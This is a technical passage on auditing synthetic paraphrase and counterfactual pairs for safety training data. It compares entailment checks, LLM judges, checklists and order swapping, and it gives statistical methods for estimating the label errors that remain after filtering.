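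In early training sets, sentences that shared many words usually meant the same thing, so a paraphrase classifier could rely on word overlap. PAWS, released in 2019, was designed to remove this shortcut. Its pairs consist of sentences with nearly the same words, produced by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and people judged whether each pair had the same meaning. "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" would be a typical negative example. According to Nighojkar and Licato, adding PAWS to the training data raised the best models' accuracy on the PAWS test set from 40% to 85%.

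That improvement doesn't carry over well to other texts. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) combined ten datasets into a broader test, *PARAPHRASUS*. Three of the datasets mix paraphrases with non-paraphrases, five contain only non-paraphrases, and two contain only paraphrases. They tested XLM-R, a small multilingual model trained on PAWS, and Llama 3 8B, which they simply asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". PAWS-X in the table is a multilingual version of PAWS. The overall error is the average of the errors on the three groups of datasets.

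| Method | Error on PAWS-X | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R trained on PAWS | 15.2% | 30.0% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases" | 44.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | 38.1% | 1.6% | 36.4% | 25.7% |

The model trained on PAWS was by far the best on PAWS-X, yet it accepted as paraphrases 30% of sentence pairs that clearly differed in meaning. Michail and colleagues suspect it learned quirks of how PAWS was made. Replacing a quarter of the difficult negative examples with random, easy ones reduced the overall error slightly, to 26.3%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%.

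The wording of the question affected how strictly Llama 3 judged pairs. The word "paraphrases" gave the lowest overall error, but "semantically equivalent" may be better for an audit. With that wording, Llama 3 accepted only 1.2% of the non-paraphrases. It also rejected 41% of the paraphrases, which may be acceptable to a developer who can easily generate more data.

But the 1.2% applies to pairs that are fairly easy to tell apart. Michail and colleagues also labelled 338 very similar pairs by hand, and the same prompt got 37.6% of them wrong. These pairs are hard for people too. The two annotators initially disagreed on 56 of them. Llama also got some much simpler pairs wrong. Under all three prompts, it labelled "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as not paraphrases.

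Michail and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the 20.9% error is not an estimate for current models.

### Questions, commands and long texts

Prompts are mostly questions and commands, which are neither true nor false, but an NLI model still assigns them entailment labels. The model in Nighojkar and Licato's study labeled "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?" as entailing each other.

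The usual remedy is to restate each prompt as a claim about the user. "Suggest a quick dinner without nuts" becomes "The user asks for a quick dinner without nuts." That claim entails "The user asks for a quick dinner", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test detects that the nut restriction was lost. Restating also keeps any purpose the prompt mentions, so the test can distinguish between asking which cleaners give off toxic gas and asking for help making it.

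A fixed template is safer than asking a language model to restate each prompt, because the model could introduce its own changes. The accuracy figures above come from ordinary sentences and answers, not from restated requests, so a developer would still need to test the method on some hand-labelled prompts.

If a long response loses one warning, the model may overlook the difference because almost everything else in the two versions still matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to break long biographies into separate factual claims. An audit can do the same with both versions, then check whether the rewrite entails each claim in the original, which finds dropped content, and whether the original entails each claim in the rewrite, which finds added content.

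The pair should then get its lowest claim score, not the average. If 19 claims score 0.99 and a missing warning scores 0.05, the average is 0.94, which looks fine, but the lowest score identifies the missing warning.

Checking each claim separately produces more false alarms. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of good claims and its errors are independent, a valid pair with 20 claims on each side has a 55% chance of failing at least one of the 40 checks (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). For long texts, it therefore makes sense to review the failed claims instead of discarding the whole pair.

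### Splitting the test for counterfactuals

The two-way entailment test can't validate a counterfactual pair, because the two texts are supposed to differ in meaning. Valid counterfactuals fail the test, and so do those that changed the wrong thing. The audit has to check that the target attribute changed and everything else stayed the same.

For the target attribute, a developer can write a statement that should be false or unsupported for the original request and true for the rewrite. In the phone example, it could be "The user wants to track another person without that person's knowledge." The developer then uses an NLI model to check whether each restated request entails this statement. The original, "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?", does not entail it. The rewrite "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" does, so that pair passes. The rewrite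 "How can I find my own lost phone?" does not, so that pair fails. Román Jaimes's contrast pairs have the same structure, with one fixed hypothesis and two versions of the premise.

Checking that the rest of the text has kept its meaning is easy when the target attribute is confined to one part. For example, a film review might say "The acting is dull, and the film runs for three hours", and the rewrite might say "The acting is superb, and the film runs for two hours." Without the opinion about the acting, the remaining claims should entail each other, but they don't because the length of the film has changed.

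Often the target attribute can't be removed so neatly. For example, little remains of the phone pair without the phone's owner and the user's aim. The developer can instead list what should stay the same and write each item as a statement, such as "The request is about a phone", "The request is about tracking" and "The user asks for instructions". For each statement, either both requests should entail it or neither should. This check finds only changes to the listed items, so it misses differences in tone or style unless a statement covers them.

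Even a perfect entailment model couldn't determine the label on its own. It can establish that a request mentions secret tracking, but whether to refuse depends on a safety policy. It also can't infer an intention that a dual-use request leaves open. For such a request, the model would classify the target statement as neither entailed nor contradicted, and a person or a judge model would have to choose the label.

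### The four example pairs

The table applies each check to pairs A to D, introduced at the beginning. The overlap figures are calculated as the share of the original's words that reappear in the rewrite. The other entries are illustrative reasoning, not measurements.

| Pair | Word overlap, minimum 0.55 | Embedding similarity | Paraphrase classifier | Two-way entailment, with questions restated | Target statement |
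|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cleaners "dangerous to mix" / "should never be mixed" (valid paraphrase) | 0.33, wrongly rejected | Probably high, accepted | Probably accepted | Should pass, but "never" could cause a false alarm | Not needed |
| B: "may" / "will cause drowsiness" (invalid paraphrase) | 0.80, wrongly accepted | Probably high, wrongly accepted | Could go either way | Rejected, because only "will" entails "may" | Not needed |
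| C: someone tracking my phone / tracking my partner's phone (valid counterfactual) | 0.50, uninformative | Shows a related topic, not a correct label | "Not a paraphrase", which is true | Fails, as it should | True only of the rewrite, so accepted |
| D: someone tracking my phone / finding my own lost phone (invalid counterfactual) | 0.50, uninformative | Shows a related topic, not a correct label | "Not a paraphrase", which is true | Fails, just like C | True of neither text, so rejected |

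The strict two-way test is the best of these methods for paraphrased statements and responses, and long texts should be tested claim by claim. Paraphrased prompts need to be restated first. Word overlap suits light edits such as those in DynaCF, which should keep most of the original wording. Low embedding scores can be used to remove clear failures from any set of paraphrases before the slower checks run. Counterfactual pairs need a target statement and a list of properties that should stay the same. If the label depends on harm, a person or a judge model still needs to check the rewrite against the policy, even when the pair passes.

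## Auditing pairs with a language model as judge

A developer can describe the criterion to a judge model in words, whereas a paraphrase classifier applies whatever standard its training data contained. For example, deciding whether a rewritten request deserves a refusal requires the safety policy, which the developer can include in the judge's prompt. The developer also supplies both texts and asks for a verdict with a reason. A judge model can also process a long response together with the prompt it answers.

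To check their pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Itai and colleagues first used a program to remove those with obvious faults, such as leftover placeholders. A language model then checked the rest against written conditions. The harmless request had to contain no hidden harmful intent, and the two requests could differ only in the intended element. That last condition is open to interpretation, as their pair about picking a lock and planning meals shows.

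A verdict is quicker to review when the judge gives a reason. If a judge rejects a paraphrase because "may" became "will", a person can confirm the change in seconds. But a judge can also describe an error correctly and still approve the pair.

### The same change in two settings

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judges still catch a changed claim when the text around it changes too. The test used 80 passages, each with one planted edit. Forty edits changed modality, 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 changed precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent").

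Judges saw each edit in two forms, one with the rest of the passage unchanged and one in which Gemma 4 31B had reworded every sentence except the edited one. Each prompt showed the original and three candidates: the edited passage, a copy that differed only in its heading, and a passage that contradicted the original. The judge had to say which candidates preserved the original's meaning. The edited passage did not preserve it in either form.

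The judges then saw the same rewrites with a checklist of the things a text commits its author to. They had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, possibility or necessity, frequency, scope and causal claim. A change in certainty was enough for rejection, even if the gist was the same. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the edited passage.

| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a wider rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
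|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Some totals are below 80 because 36 of the 960 calls gave no usable verdict, but the missing verdicts, whatever they were, could not reverse any of the differences. On passages with verdicts for both forms, the wider rewrite raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved an edit on its own but rejected it in the rewrite.

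GLM scored perfectly on isolated edits but missed 23% of the same edits in reworded passages. This is probably because an isolated edit is the only difference between the texts, while in a rewrite the judge has to pick it out from dozens of harmless changes. Machine paraphrases usually look like the rewrites, so a developer who tested GLM only on isolated edits would not have seen the errors most relevant to them.

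One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". When only "often" was changed to "always", DeepSeek rejected the edit because it altered the claim's meaning. It approved a wider rewrite that included the same change, noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its reason. With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite and cited the change in frequency. The judge had detected the change both times, but applied a looser standard of sameness to the rewrite until it was given the checklist. Such cases seem to be a minority, since only 26 of the 166 reasons for false approvals of rewrites contained both the old and the new wording.

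The study is limited by its use of one model to write all the rewrites and one annotator to choose the edits. Every passage contained a planted error, so the figures show how often these judges miss such errors, not how common the errors are in real data. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them. These shifts gave the judges more reasons to reject the rewrites, which makes the false approvals look worse. They also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for another change and missed the planted one.

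### What a checklist costs

Kaliutau did not measure how often the checklist rejects valid full paraphrases. The only valid candidates were the copies with a different heading, which should be easy to accept. GLM accepted only 69 of 77 of these copies with the checklist, compared with 74 of 78 without it.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback on two collections that people had labelled. SummEdits contains summaries that are consistent or inconsistent with their source, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries based on supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each text either with an overall verdict or with ten yes-or-no checks, all of which the text had to pass.

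| Collection | Valid texts accepted, overall verdict | Valid texts accepted, ten checks | Invalid texts caught, overall verdict | Invalid texts caught, ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | 91% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| RAGTruth | 81% | 41% | 88% | 95% |

When every check must pass, small errors add up, as when an entailment model tests a long text claim by claim. Some checks were also too strict for the task. One check rejected any conclusion beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed more than half of the faithful answers in RAGTruth.

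The content of the checks mattered far more than the choice of judge model. In a separate test on security reports, six hand-written checks passed at least 96% of correct reports, while checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed at most 8%. Most failures came from checks for things the task had not required, such as a recommended fix. Changing the judge model shifted these rates by only a few points.

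A developer should write a short checklist by hand that includes only what a valid pair must preserve. To find a faulty check, Asgari and colleagues split one point equally among the checks that failed each wrongly rejected text. If "scope" and "audience" both fail a valid paraphrase, each gets half a point. The check with the most points in total needs rewriting first. If most of the paraphrases a checklist rejects are heavily reworded, a model trained on the remaining data will learn less about ignoring wording.

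A judge may also fail to follow a written criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversations or responses. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for 16.8% of the responses by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, though the researchers checked them by hand.

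### Planted errors and valid controls

A developer can measure a judge's errors before trusting it by mixing known invalid pairs with known valid ones. Both kinds are necessary, because a judge that rejects everything catches every planted error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, uses a measure that gives such a judge no credit:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n

Here n is the number of matched items, each with a faulty and a correct version. The judge flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ items and only the correct version in b₀₁ items. The result is the share of faulty versions flagged minus the share of correct versions flagged.

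Ghafouri planted errors, such as a skipped laboratory test, in the action logs of AI agents that work with patient records. When six judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct logs. For errors that left the answer unchanged, Δ was −0.01, so their flags did not help identify those errors. Judges that also saw the agents' actions and the data the records system returned scored about 0.8.

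A judge can give steady verdicts on harmless edits and still miss harmful ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven judges grade whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes of format or word order, but changed for only 31.9% of edits that overstated the claim. Judges reacted to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of removed hedges. These judges graded claims against evidence instead of comparing two texts, so the rates don't carry over directly to paraphrase audits. Still, the low rate for removed hedges suggests that a test set should include many changes from "may" to "will".

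The planted errors need checking too. Three annotators reviewed the edits in that study, and a majority judged that only 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim did so. Among edits of tense and modality, only 26 of 45 did. Some controls that were meant to be harmless were also faulty, because a model asked to pad a sentence had added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. The researchers dropped all 92 controls that lengthened a sentence because the annotators could not agree on them.

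The invented examples below follow from these results. Each control is reworded about as much as the planted error, so a judge can't tell them apart by how much the wording changed.

| Original and stated relation | Planted error | Valid control |
|---|---|---|
| "This medicine may cause drowsiness. Do not drive after taking it." Paraphrase. | "Drowsiness will follow a dose of this medicine, so stay off the road." | "Drowsiness can follow a dose of this medicine, so do not drive afterwards." |
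| "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?" Counterfactual, "answer" to "refuse". | "How can I see which apps are tracking my phone?" | "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" |
| The same question and stated relation. | "How can I read my partner's messages without them knowing?" | "How can I secretly follow my partner's location through their phone?" |

A judge that checks only labels will approve the last planted error, which changes the task from tracking to reading messages.

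The judge should also get credit for a planted error only if it gives the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scores judges this way. Its judges check whether an answer cites a technical standard that has been replaced, and an objection counts only if it identifies the newer standard. The same rule would have shown whether Kaliutau's checklist caught the planted changes or other ones.

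Shah and colleagues' results also give a reason to hide the intended label from the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 replaced standards when it saw only the texts, but only one when the prompt also contained a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine. A stored label of "refuse" in the prompt could mislead a judge in the same way, although this experiment did not test labels. It is safer to ask the judge to classify the rewrite and let a program compare the answer with the stored label. In Mazza and Levi's system, by contrast, one model argues for the label before the judges vote.

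### Order swapping

When a judge compares two texts, their order can change the verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judges to choose the better of two closely matched summaries of a news article. Swapping the summaries reversed the judges' choice for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Order can't affect which summary is better, so at least one verdict in each reversal was wrong.

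When the judge could answer "equal" and was asked to reflect on each criterion, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 44% to 65% less often. Auditors of counterfactual pairs should similarly ask the judge which request deserves a refusal, allow "both" and "neither" as answers, and accept a pair only if the judge answers correctly in both orders.

Getting the same verdict in both orders is still weak evidence that the verdict is correct. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated almost no position bias for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but a strong preference for the later text in Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the two judges that approved about 78% of the changes Kaliutau planted in rewritten passages.

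### An audit loop: Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, used order swapping to filter training data. Their aim was to train small judges that decide whether a single response meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each labelled response, the loop works as follows:

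1. DeepSeek-V3.2, the synthesizer, writes another response to the same query, intended to have the opposite label.
2. DeepSeek-R1, the auditor, decides which of the two responses meets the criterion.
3. The auditor decides again with the responses in reverse order.
4. If both verdicts match the intended labels, the pair enters the training data in both orders.
5. Otherwise, the synthesizer tries again. After a set number of failures, the loop discards the item.

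The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of six criteria. Its average macro-F1 was 90.4 when the training data included the audited pairs and 87.9 with the original responses alone. The 2.5-point gain doesn't show how much the auditor contributed, because the researchers never trained on unaudited pairs and adding the pairs nearly doubled the number of training examples.

The paper doesn't report how often the auditor accepted a pair, but the training set sizes imply that about 3,142 of 3,436 items (91%) had an accepted pair after retries. The rate ranged from 85% for factual correctness to 99% for whether a text reads as machine-written. The share of first drafts that passed could be much lower.

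Retries also make an invalid pair more likely to pass. Suppose the synthesizer can't write a valid counterfactual for some item, and the auditor wrongly approves 10% of the synthesizer's attempts. If these errors are independent, the chance that an invalid pair gets through rises from 10% with one attempt to 41% with up to five (1 − 0.9⁵). Developers should therefore record the number of attempts and check the pairs that needed several.

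The auditor is asked which response meets the criterion, so it could choose a slightly improved response in both orders even if that response still fails. Judging each response separately would catch such failures.

The audit also doesn't test for off-target changes. In the published example, the query is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives a few conditions for doing it, and the counterfactual is a refusal with an offer of safety advice. The labels are right, but a judge trained on many such pairs could learn to recognise refusals instead of harmful content.

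*Terminal-Universe* (2026) includes the missing comparison between filtered and unfiltered training data, but for recordings of AI agents working on a computer. Training only on recordings that had passed a verifier raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 on a harder set of tasks, with half the data. On another set, the score rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. The reported spread of 2 to 3 points is about as large as the larger gain, so the benefit of filtering is uncertain even here.

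### Shared blind spots

An audit works best when the judge catches the mistakes that the generator makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 paraphrases are invalid. In 50 of them, the generator treated "may" and "will" as interchangeable, and the other 50 contain unrelated errors. A judge with the same weakness might catch 45 of the unrelated errors but only five of the "may"/"will" errors. Fifty invalid pairs would remain, 45 of them with the same fault, and training on them would consistently teach a model to ignore differences in certainty.

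A second judge helps less than it seems if its errors overlap with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. In this example, making the judge more accurate helps more than making it more independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 8.2%, while cutting one model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 6.3% with the correlation still at 0.36.

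The measurements fit this pattern. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, mainly by training simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

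Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a judge from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *Truth or Twist?*, the judges that came closest to human flip rates were from another model family and had no task-specific fine-tuning.

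In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors in code and documents. One review by the model that wrote them plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer. But the combination did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may reflect the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Song could not verify some of the records for the writer's own reviews.

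Kaliutau's results are ambiguous for the same reason. Gemma was the most lenient judge of both the rewrites, which it wrote, and the isolated edits, which it did not. Its leniency toward the rewrites could therefore come from a blind spot shared by writer and judge, or from being lenient in general. In Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation, the synthesizer and auditor are both DeepSeek models, so the auditor is independent of the small judge being trained but perhaps not of the synthesizer.

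A judge from a different model family than the generator is a sensible default, but scores on planted errors and valid controls are a better basis for choosing one. The planted errors should include mistakes that people have found in the generator's own output, because a judge with the same weakness would miss them. People should also read a random sample of the pairs that the judge approved. If they review only rejected pairs, or pairs on which two judges disagree, they will miss errors that every judge accepts.

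## Estimating the errors that remain after filtering

Every filter lets some invalid pairs through. The share of invalid pairs left in the data is the residual noise. It depends on the share of pairs that were invalid before filtering (p), the share of those that the filter catches (s), and the share of valid pairs that it wrongly rejects (f):

residual noise = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

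Residual noise is the share of pairs passing the filter that are invalid. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 pairs, 15% of them invalid, and the filter catches 80% of the invalid pairs but also rejects 10% of the valid ones. Of the 1,500 invalid pairs, 300 pass. Of the 8,500 valid pairs, 7,650 pass. The residual noise is therefore 300 / 7,950, or 3.8%.

| Invalid before filtering (p) | Invalid pairs caught (s) | Valid pairs rejected (f) | Valid pairs left | Invalid pairs left | Residual noise |
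|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 10% | 7,650 | 300 | 3.8% |
| 15% | 40% | 10% | 7,650 | 900 | 10.5% |
| 15% | 80% | 30% | 5,950 | 300 | 4.8% |
| 42% | 80% | 10% | 5,220 | 840 | 13.9% |

The last row uses the average failure rate that people found in Wang and colleagues' film reviews. The filter is the same as in the first row, but it leaves more than three times as much noise because the generator made more mistakes. Estimating the remaining noise therefore requires an estimate of p as well as the filter's accuracy.

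### Working back from the rejection rate

A developer can see how many pairs the filter rejected, but not how many were invalid. In the first row, the filter rejects 1,200 invalid pairs and 850 valid ones, or 20.5% of the total, although only 15% are invalid. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long familiar in epidemiology, corrects an observed rate r for the filter's known errors:

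p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15, the true share.

The values of s and f come from running the filter on pairs that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to judge models and show how to include that uncertainty. In the notation used here, the standard error of p is approximately

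√[ r(1 − r)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)

where n is the number of filtered pairs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of invalid and valid pairs that people labelled. With 10,000 filtered pairs and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the 95% interval is about 15% ± 7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, because most pairs are valid and a small error in f affects all of them. Labelling 160 valid pairs and 40 invalid ones would narrow the interval to about ± 6 points for the same work. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few pairs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

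The correction fails when the filter is poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agent conversations in which a judge model flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects, and points out that the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true defect rate.

It can also fail without warning. Suppose the filter above catches 80% of the errors in its test set but only 40% of a new generator's subtler errors. It would reject 14.5% of the new pairs, and the formula would give an invalid share of 6.4% when the true share is 15%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured differences of this kind. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, s − f was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear worse with high confidence. Developers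 should therefore remeasure s and f whenever they change the generator.

### What a small audit can rule out

A simpler method is to have people read a random sample of the pairs that passed the filter. The share they find invalid directly estimates the residual noise, without requiring s or f.

The sample size limits what such an audit can show. If a share e of the pairs is invalid, the chance of finding no errors in n independent pairs is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 3% and n = 100, that chance is just under 5%, so a clean audit of 100 pairs puts an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate at 95% confidence. In general the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error. The 3% limit applies to the 100 harmless twins that Choi and colleagues checked. The six errors in Ravuru and Srivastava's audit of 100 rewrites are compatible with an error rate between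 about 2% and 13%.

A random sample may contain very few pairs of a rare kind. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the data into groups and sampling from each. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited their DriftBench dataset this way in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*. The dataset's 880 pairs test whether a program detects that an AI agent's written instructions are out of date. People checked a random fifth of each group, 176 pairs in all. The last column of the table shows the results of the calculation above for their counts.

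| Kind of pair | Pairs | Audited | Corrected | Wrong labels | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated changes that matter | 174 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 8% |
| Real changes that matter | 107 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 13% |
| No change | 49 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Changes of format only | 300 | 60 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Harmless changes of value | 250 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| All | 880 | 176 | 14 | 0 | 1.7% |

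The 14 corrections concerned details such as how a version number was written. The overall result is reassuring, but the audit shows much less about any single group. (The true limits are slightly lower, because the auditors read a fifth of each group and the column treats the groups as very large.)

Developers can also sample more heavily where they expect errors, as long as they weight the results. Suppose 7,000 accepted pairs have clear intent and 950 are dual-use. An audit of 100 pairs from each group finds one error among the clear-intent pairs and ten among the dual-use pairs. Pooling the samples gives 11 errors in 200, or 5.5%. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by the group's size: (7,000 × 1% + 950 × 10%) / 7,950 = 2.1%.

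### Pairs from the same seed

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but pipelines often make many pairs from one seed text. In DriftBench, 773 of the 880 pairs come from 49 sets of instructions. If a seed is ambiguous, every pair made from it may be wrong in the same way.

A standard approximation for the effective sample size is n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where n is the number of pairs audited, k is the number of pairs per seed, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a seed. With ten pairs from each of ten seeds and ρ = 0.5, the 100 audited pairs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Finding no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 15%. The easiest remedy is to draw seeds at random and audit one pair from each.

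If the audit includes several pairs per seed, the developer can resample whole seeds to get an interval that accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same seed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The pairs came from 82 scientific papers. Each round draws 82 papers with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each, redraws the classifier's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 estimates produced this way.

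### Errors that pile up in one place

A low average error rate can hide a group in which most labels are wrong. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They used a small judge model to classify which replies were refusals. Their main measure was the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones.

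For the 2026 version of the paper, three people read 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a real answer, often after a long disclaimer. A rule-based screen caught 123 of those 136 and wrongly flagged 15 of the 364 true refusals. The screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%) of all 218,901 replies labelled as refusals.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct this figure. Here s is 123/136, or 90.4%, and f is 15/364, or 4.1%, so the corrected figure is (0.365 − 0.041) / (0.904 − 0.041), or about 37.5%. However, the screen flagged only 27.6% of the 500 replies that people read, compared with 36.5% of the full data. That gap is far too large to be chance in a simple random sample, so the sample probably had a different mix of replies, and the screen's error rates on the full data may differ too.

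When Zahraei and colleagues counted the flagged replies as answers, the average difference in refusal rates fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but it fell from 20.5 to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. These two models account for more than the whole fall in the average, since the difference rose slightly for several others. Both tend to write long, hedged replies, which the judge mistook for refusals. Almost all of the original difference for FANAR-1.9B was therefore an artefact of wrong labels, which the small change in the average does not show.

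The same can happen with contrast pairs. If 200 of the 300 invalid pairs in the first example were among 500 dual-use pairs, the overall noise would still be 3.8%, but 40% of the dual-use pairs would be invalid. Developers should therefore report residual noise separately for each generator, topic and kind of pair.

### Error rates in published safety data

Audits of existing safety datasets show how much the estimated error rate depends on the method. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, an early survey, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated that 6.16% of labels were wrong on average across 11 sets of labels for harmful text. The estimates ranged from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness conversations. An algorithm found these errors, and people did not check all of them.

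The algorithm treats a label as suspect if the texts with the most similar embeddings have a different label. This is a poor way to check counterfactual pairs. A harmful request and its harmless version should be very similar and have opposite labels, so the algorithm is more likely to flag better pairs.

For BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety, Zhu and colleagues put the rate of wrong labels at 7.0%. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives 14.67%, counting a label as wrong only if all three reviewers agreed. The reviewers saw only content that a model had flagged as a violation despite its label, so they could not find errors that the model shared with the dataset. They also applied more recent safety policies, so some of the "errors" may be changes of policy.

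Wrong labels are also unevenly distributed. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed disagreements between its guard and public benchmarks, and attributed 77% of the guard's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms to benchmark errors. Judged by HaloGuard's policy, the benchmarks labelled too much harmless content harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and agreed with the original label for 72.5%. They often found the opposite error, and changed labels from safe to harmful more often among prompts written to disguise their intent (18.7%) than among the rest (7.0%).

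Finer labels leave more room for error. Human reviewers checked every item in *ATBench* (2026), a set of recorded agent actions, and changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Among the items that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the recorded source of risk, type of failure or kind of harm. Developers can ignore those errors only if they train on the verdict alone.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

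All these estimates assume that each pair has one correct label. But careful people will disagree about some pairs, so a low agreement score can come from careless annotation or real ambiguity.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement between annotators. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI for entailment and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counts as an error if the people who chose it rejected all their own reasons for it.

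In one text, a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the question is whether such inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator first chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. On a second reading, the annotator rejected that reason because the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest.

The annotators chose 878 labels (counting each label once per item), and by this test 129 of them (14.7%) were wrong. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (1 is perfect) without the labels and reasons that their own authors had rejected. Items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels, so the low initial score reflected both mistakes and ambiguity. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary data should have lower rates of both. The test is also imperfect, since two of the other annotators accepted the reason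 about cents that its own author rejected.

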